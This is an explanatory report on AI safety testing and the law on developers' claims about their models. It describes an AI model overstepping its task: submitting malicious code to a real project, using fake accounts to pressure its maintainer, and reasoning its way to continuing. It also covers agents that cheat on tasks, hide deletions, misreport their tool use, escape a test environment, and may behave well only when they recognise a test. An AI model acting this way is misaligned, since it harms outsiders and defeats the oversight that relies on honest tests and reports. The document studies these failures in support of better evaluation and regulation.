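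In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the challenge and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 instances of unsanctioned action, some by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 122 attempts at two challenges.

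The rate of 21% (nine runs in 43) may not hold in ordinary tasks, because most users do not set Mythos 5 hacking challenges and the released product has safeguards that AISI had turned off. Good and bad test results can both misstate the rate in use. But a single run in which the model attacks somebody disproves the claim that it would never do so, which no number of runs without an attack could prove.

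Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, in August, AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. If the model had made an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it.

### Replaying the attack

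Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person or be out of scope.

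With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Instructions about scope normally come from the user or the system prompt, so a model might follow them more reliably there. The count of attacks includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

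These results undermine any safety test that only asks a model what it should do. Mythos 5 would often have passed such a test and then attacked. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

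Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had no access to training details that could confirm this.

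### A hundred more scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a chance to attack someone outside the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
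|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
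| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the score supports different claims about each model. In most cases, an obstacle such as a step it could not complete kept GPT-5.5 from attacking, so it might attack in an easier setting. OpenAI's more capable later models did attack. A developer that advertised GPT-5.5's score as evidence of restraint would be misreading it, because the score mostly reflects a lack of skill or opportunity.

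Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low for another reason. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reasoned at such length that, before the test was due to end, it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The researchers think its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on simulated networks, it allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to keep improving with more tokens. The result shows what the model could do with that much computing, and an attacker may be willing to pay for more.

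Opus 5.5's rate of zero comes from running each of 100 scenarios three times. If all 300 runs were independent, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 1%. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, it could be as high as 3%.

### When the model recognises the test

Three models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to reason that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have learned to respect limits, or to recognise when they are being tested.

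Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether improved training or evaluation awareness explained the lower rates, so they would not confidently credit better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Both factors could have contributed.

Suppose, for example, that a model attacks in 30% of the runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of test runs, its test score will be 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 5% of comparable tasks in real use, it will attack in 28.5% of them. AISI's results do not show that any of the newer models behaves this way, but a score of 0.3% cannot rule it out.

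Even if testers look only at runs in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, they may include runs in which it did suspect one, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified the test as an alignment evaluation 45% of the time, although it had rarely mentioned that possibility during the task. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

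A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. This could have the opposite effect on the score, because a model that thinks no real people are involved has less reason to hold back. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Even so, the attacks were outside the task it had been given.

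Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation, since models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 made this mistake in July, and OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A harmful action is therefore still important evidence even if the model called the situation fake. Good behaviour, however, is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested.

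UK AISI has applied similar caution to good results. In its tests, two models refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did, but it wrote that this was "not sufficient to conclude" that they would never undermine such work in real conditions. It could not rule out evaluation awareness, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### Predicting behaviour from real conversations

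A test is harder for a model to recognise if it consists of messages that users actually wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then measures the share of replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model used. These shares are the forecast for the new model, and OpenAI can check the forecast after release by applying the same grader to real conversations.

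The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. Conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. The test was whether each method could predict the direction of change when a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was right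 84% of the time.

The simulation also estimated the rates themselves reasonably well. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

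The largest error concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, they calculate, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

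Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately, because only the developer has its recent conversations. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted in 63.9% of cases which of two models would misbehave more. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data.

This work is the closest AI equivalent to comparing a backtest with live returns, since the developer makes a numerical forecast and later checks it. However, the main results cover ordinary chat, in which the new model writes a single reply. Mythos 5's attack developed over a long task with many tools, and a simulation of such a task must also include believable responses from websites and other software. In a separate experiment on coding work by OpenAI's employees, the researchers gave the simulator aids such as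 a copy of the code from the time. With those aids, an AI judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

Simulations still tend to miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. Simulations can also miss problems with new abilities, because users of the old model never asked it to do things that only the new one can do.

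Checking a forecast also requires someone to notice the harm, which can mean searching many transcripts for misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but that search did not include a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made them seem acceptable.

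### One rate from 25 scenarios

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests. The security company Gray Swan launched an independent source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private and publishes every result. A developer could still advertise only its model's best result from the 17 benchmarks, but readers can look up the others.

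In one benchmark, Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

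A customer could see cheating much more or less often than an average of 0.8% suggests. A model would get that score if it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating in 20% of tasks, while other customers might see none. The score also depends on which scenarios Gray Swan included. The same model would have scored 0% if that scenario had been left out, and 4% if five of the 25 had been like it.

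Large differences between models are less sensitive to these choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, and replacing one or two could not bring its rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is only 0.3 points above Astra's, and a difference of 7.5 points in a single scenario could produce that gap.

Cheating rates can be much higher on harder or more tempting tasks. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) examined 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of all the logs it examined, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. These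 percentages don't all have the same denominator, so part of the spread comes from how each study counted.

Test results also depend on the instructions. When Kouremetis warned the models that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed what they must not do, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A developer could truthfully publish the 8.5%, but customers would learn little from it about how a model behaves when they give it a task without such a warning.

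## Present law on AI developers' claims

No US federal law prescribes a warning for AI benchmark scores or limits who may see them, as CFTC and SEC rules do for backtests. But advertising law requires AI developers to have evidence for the claims they make when selling a model, and newer laws in several places cover statements about severe risks.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) said that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies they have a reasonable basis for it. A seller without that basis breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC may drop a case or seek a narrower order because of later evidence, but that evidence cannot replace what the seller should have had before making the claim.

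If an advertisement refers to specific support, as in "tests prove," the seller must have at least that support. If it doesn't, the FTC decides how much evidence the seller needs by considering the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts consider reasonable. The seller also needs evidence for anything the advertisement reasonably implies.

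Suppose a developer advertises that its model "scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified." The test result supports that claim. Saying that the model "fixes 80% of real software faults" would require far more evidence, because METR estimated that about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge. Some readers might take the first claim to mean the second, and the FTC could use a consumer survey to find out how many do.

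### The 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the figure came from students in Norway, who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it was 98.3% accurate on academic text. Workado did no testing of its own, but promoted the software mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and for text from several AI models the students had not used.

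The students had also published weaker results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. When it announced the case, the FTC compared the advertised 98% with 53%, and its consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss."

Comparing 98.3% with 53.2% is unfair to Workado, because the first figure is the share of all texts the model classified correctly and the second is its success rate on AI-written texts alone. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model caught about 53 of every 100 AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4 of every 100 human ones, where a coin toss would have flagged 50. The 98.3% should be compared with the 74.5%, which also covers both kinds of text, and that gap is still enough to show that Workado's claim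 had no basis.

Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness," according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. Most sellers don't have to disclose their evidence until the FTC asks for it.

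The order normally lasts 20 years but covers only products that detect AI-generated content. It imposes no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Each violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088. An AI developer that borrowed a benchmark score in the same way would risk an order and embarrassment, but probably not a large payment to the FTC.

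The case is a good precedent against a developer that uses a score from one kind of task to sell a model for another, but a weaker one against selective reporting. A developer that publishes only the best score from 27 private versions has a real test result for the version it names, so the FTC would have to argue that readers assumed there had been only one attempt.

### A hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000

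Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false but confidently worded output from an AI model. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, alleging that the figure was probably inaccurate and had deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

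To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a tester must check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe error. If the tester finds one, the required sample rises to about 474,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a sample, but a person or a reliable program would have had to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record.

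Readers also can't interpret the rate without knowing what the company counted. If 1 in 100,000 is the share of summaries with a severe error, it implies 54 bad summaries in 5.4 million. If it is the share of individual statements with a severe error, and each summary contains 50 statements, then about one summary in 2,000 has a severe error, or 2,700 summaries.

Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, Pieces must clearly disclose what a metric means when it advertises one, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. It must also disclose how it calculated the metric and any known risk of error, according to State AG Report. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces may have a third party substantiate the metric instead of explaining it.

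It would have been better to require both a definition and an outside check. A definition alone lets a hospital's staff see whether the metric measures what they care about, but they must trust the number. An outside check alone can show that the number is right, but perhaps for a definition of "severe" that the hospital would not accept.

No court decided whether the rate was accurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate correctly. Privacy World (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement did not impose any. The settlement lasts five years, although Texas can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks.

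### The 2026 inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The Workado and Pieces cases each concerned a small company and a single number. In 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer and confirmed it on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

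On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It also planned to question METR, the organisation behind several of the programming studies, according to CBS News, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

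On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, and that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and this one seems to be mostly about safety incidents. But by comparing marketing materials with internal records, the FTC can check whether a developer had evidence for its safety claims when it made them. It could do the same for benchmark scores, although nothing public suggests it has asked about them. Under its 1984 policy, the FTC rarely announces a substantiation inquiry before it ends, so there may be others the public does not know about.

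The Associated Press (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A group of other states filed a similar suit in October. California's attorney general sued on 16 November over OpenAI's assurances about how it tests models before releasing them.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only days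 later, from Hugging Face.

California is relying on its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the court accepts the claim that OpenAI misled the public, a developer could be liable for what it says about its laboratory as well as its products. Evidence of the alleged falsehood would be in the company's own records, as with F-Squared's backtest, and no benchmark score would have exposed it.

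### What the frontier-model laws reach

Legislators have also written rules specifically for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers make many of the relevant claims in system cards, which describe a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, and in safety frameworks, which set out a company's standing plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The table shows how far the main laws cover these documents and the scores in an ordinary launch announcement.

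| Law | Benchmark score in an announcement | System card | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Covered if it promotes a product | Covered if it promotes a product | Covered if it promotes a product |
| California's SB 53 | Covered only if it is a statement about catastrophic risk | Can serve as the required transparency report | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
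| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not directly covered | No general duty to publish one, but regulators can demand test results | Signatories must write one if their models pose systemic risk |

The frontier laws apply mainly to safety claims, so a claim of a high score on a mathematics or programming test still falls mostly under general advertising law.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making the state the first to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

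Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and disclose whether outside evaluators took part (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Fortune (2026) describes a catastrophe under the law as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

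SB 53 bars developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2025). The ban applies wherever a statement appears, not only in the required reports. For example, it covers a developer's announcement that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon because it did badly on a biology test.

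Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A developer may sincerely conclude that its model lacks dangerous abilities after it fails one attempt at each dangerous task, but the state could still argue that this conclusion was unreasonable. The state's case would be stronger if the developer's own researchers had found that the model recognised the tests and the system card left this out.

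The state must still prove that the statement was materially false or misleading. Under the FTC's doctrine, the agency need only show that the seller lacked adequate evidence. This difference matters for safety claims because it may take years to learn whether a model could have helped with an attack, while an investigator can find out fairly quickly what tests the developer ran.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the good-faith exception among the late changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower figure is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits, Steptoe notes. Without audits, the state and the public mostly depend on the developer's own account. Developers may also redact their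 reports to protect trade secrets or security, according to ZwillGen, which may remove details an expert would need.

The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that expects such disputes has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

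The ban on misleading statements could also discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk except in the required reports, where they must address it. They can keep quiet in interviews and blog posts, where employees have sometimes been more candid.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet binding in early December 2026. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

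Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that states should start with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into a statute, since SWE-bench Verified went from a standard measure to a discredited one in under two years. But a legislature could require a developer to report how it tested a model, whichever benchmark it used.

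### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for these models a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses "systemic risk," which the law presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, the developer must also evaluate it with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave and reduce the risks found.

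If a developer breaks these rules or gives the Commission misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. However, the AI Act does not specifically punish a misleading score in a launch announcement. EU consumer law fills part of this gap because it bans misleading advertising to consumers and lets national authorities require traders to produce evidence for their factual claims.

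A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. They also agree to put enough effort into testing to bring out a model's abilities and to reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

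OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that sign the code as complying with state law too. This would have spared developers some duplicate work, but Californians would have seen less than they do under SB 53. The code's model reports go mainly to the AI Office, and signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce systemic risk.

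### Voluntary reporting standards

None of these laws specifies exactly how developers should report a test, but researchers have proposed standards that do. STREAM, which researchers published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report what the test measured, how the evaluators graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how well people did on the same tasks, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions about risk. STREAM includes a three-page template, so the paperwork alone is not a great burden.

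NIST's January 2026 draft guidance covers automated benchmarks more generally and is also voluntary. There is little direct evidence on how many developers follow either document. Companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help run. The researchers changed the criteria in between, so the drop does not prove that companies became more secretive, but 40 is still a low score. The index also covers topics such as training data and energy use, and a company could score badly on those while reporting its safety tests well.

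Voluntary standards could still acquire some legal force. When the FTC judges whether a company had enough evidence for a claim, one factor is how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. If most evaluators come to expect a confidence interval and the number of attempts, a developer that leaves both out will find it harder to argue that its evidence was adequate. This would take years and probably require a contested case, unlike Workado's, which settled.

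### Amodei's proposal

Some developers want stricter laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress require frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block training it considered too risky. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause.

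Outside testing would fill the main gap in SB 53, because a regulator would no longer have to rely on results from the company that gains from them. It would not by itself make the tests good. UK AISI is independent of developers, but it still could not tell whether the newest Claude models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Evaluators with access to training records would at least have more evidence.

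David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic could pay for outside testing more easily than a new company could. But a law can exempt small developers, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold, and outside testers would examine Anthropic's own models first. The charge gives Congress a reason to look closely at who bears the costs, but it does not show that the testing would be useless.

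### Required statements and the First Amendment

The US Constitution limits a legislature's power to make companies speak. The leading case on advertising is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to disclose those possible costs.

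Under the *Zauderer* test, a government may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts also accept other purposes, such as telling consumers where their food comes from. Courts apply a stricter test to requirements that fall outside *Zauderer* and often reject them.

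In the late 1990s, publishers who sold trading newsletters and software to the general public, but did not manage anyone's money, challenged the CFTC under the First Amendment. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal district court ruled that the CFTC could not make such publishers register before they published, and in 2000 the agency exempted them from registration. In *Commodity Trend Service v. CFTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the law against fraud by trading advisors, even as applied to a publisher, because the government may punish fraudulent speech. *Commodity Trend Service* therefore supports a law against false AI benchmark scores, but *Taucher* would be an obstacle to one that required evaluators to get a licence before publishing results.

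The CFTC's warning for simulated results fits *Zauderer* fairly well, because it appears beside the seller's own figures and consists mostly of facts about them. The blunter warning tested by Johnson and colleagues, that past performance is irrelevant, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Many fund managers dispute it, and a court might decide that it is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

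A disclosure law may be unconstitutional if it requires companies to report more than facts, as *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement forced companies to speak on controversial subjects and did not regulate advertising. The court found it probably unconstitutional, and in 2025 California agreed not to enforce it.

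A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had ruled against a California law that made online businesses assess how their services could harm children and report this to the state. That law closely resembles SB 53, which makes developers assess and report on the risk of catastrophe, so the ruling could be used against SB 53. California could respond that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and mostly requires the results of tests on their own products. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as much a matter of opinion as harm to children.

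SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than its reporting duties, at least for statements that promote a product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The state would find it much harder to punish an executive for playing down the risk of catastrophe in a newspaper essay about policy, because the essay is not advertising.

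Courts have begun to rule on AI disclosure laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-generated election content. The law exempted parodies only if they carried a label in type as large as the largest text in the video, and the judge found that such a label could fill the screen. The case concerned political satire, which the law protects far more than advertising. But the objection to the label's size also applies to commercial warnings, so a legislature would be unwise to require 100 words beside every benchmark score on a chart.

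xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued. This was a preliminary ruling, but it suggests that courts may treat a factual description of how a company made its product more leniently than a report on contested opinions.

By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a developer that advertises a score to disclose how many versions it tested, how many attempts it allowed and whether customers can buy the version that earned the score. A mandatory statement that benchmark scores do not predict real usefulness would be harder to defend, because developers would dispute it and could cite METR's finding that maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its lower-scoring predecessor.

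## Which finance rules could carry over to AI claims

Each finance rule addresses a particular fault in how sellers present results. The table gives the nearest equivalent of each rule for an AI developer that advertises a benchmark score.

| Rule | Fault it addresses | Equivalent for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | Clients mistake a simulated return for a real one | A set sentence beside each advertised score |
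| Explanation of assumptions | The figure depends on choices that clients cannot see | The version, settings, tools, number of attempts and source of rivals' scores |
| Audience condition | The figure reaches people who cannot judge it | The developer shows scores only to buyers who can evaluate them |
| Ban | No wording makes the figure safe to advertise | The developer may not advertise certain scores at all |
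| Priority of live results | Sellers keep advertising a simulation after real results disappoint | Results from actual use replace the launch score |
| Record-keeping | Nobody can check the claim afterwards | Logs of every test run, with the version and settings |
| Complete reporting | Sellers show only their best results | The developer reports every result that meets criteria set beforehand |

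### Warnings and explanations

A fixed warning takes almost no effort to add, and anyone can check that a developer has printed it. With backtests, it is most useful for labeling results as simulated. Benchmark scores rarely need such a label, since a reader who sees "80% on SWE-Bench Pro" can tell that the number came from a test. Readers are less likely to know how well the score predicts results in their own work, and the experiments on fund advertisements suggest that they will not learn this from a standard warning. A label would still have helped with Llama 4, whose advertised rating belonged to a version that customers could not download.

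An explanation of assumptions is more useful because a developer's choices can change a score by many points, and the developer already knows what they were. If developers wrote the explanations in their own words, as advisers do under the SEC's rule, buyers would struggle to compare them. A fixed, ordered list of facts would solve much of this problem, and voluntary AI reporting standards such as STREAM come close to providing one.

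A good explanation may also make the fixed warning redundant. Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026) reports that FINRA took this view of the warning it had once proposed for projections. The same reasoning fits AI scores well, provided the explanation appears beside the score and not behind a link, where Titan's was.

### Limits on who sees a score, and which scores they see

An audience condition would keep scores from lay readers, who may ignore any caveat, but it would do far more harm with benchmark scores than with backtests. Few people outside an investment firm and its clients need to see its backtests, whereas scientists, governments and the public use benchmark scores to follow what AI can do. Stanford HAI notes that interpretations of benchmark results already influence regulation and funding decisions, and OpenAI uses capability measurements in its decisions about deployment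 and safety.

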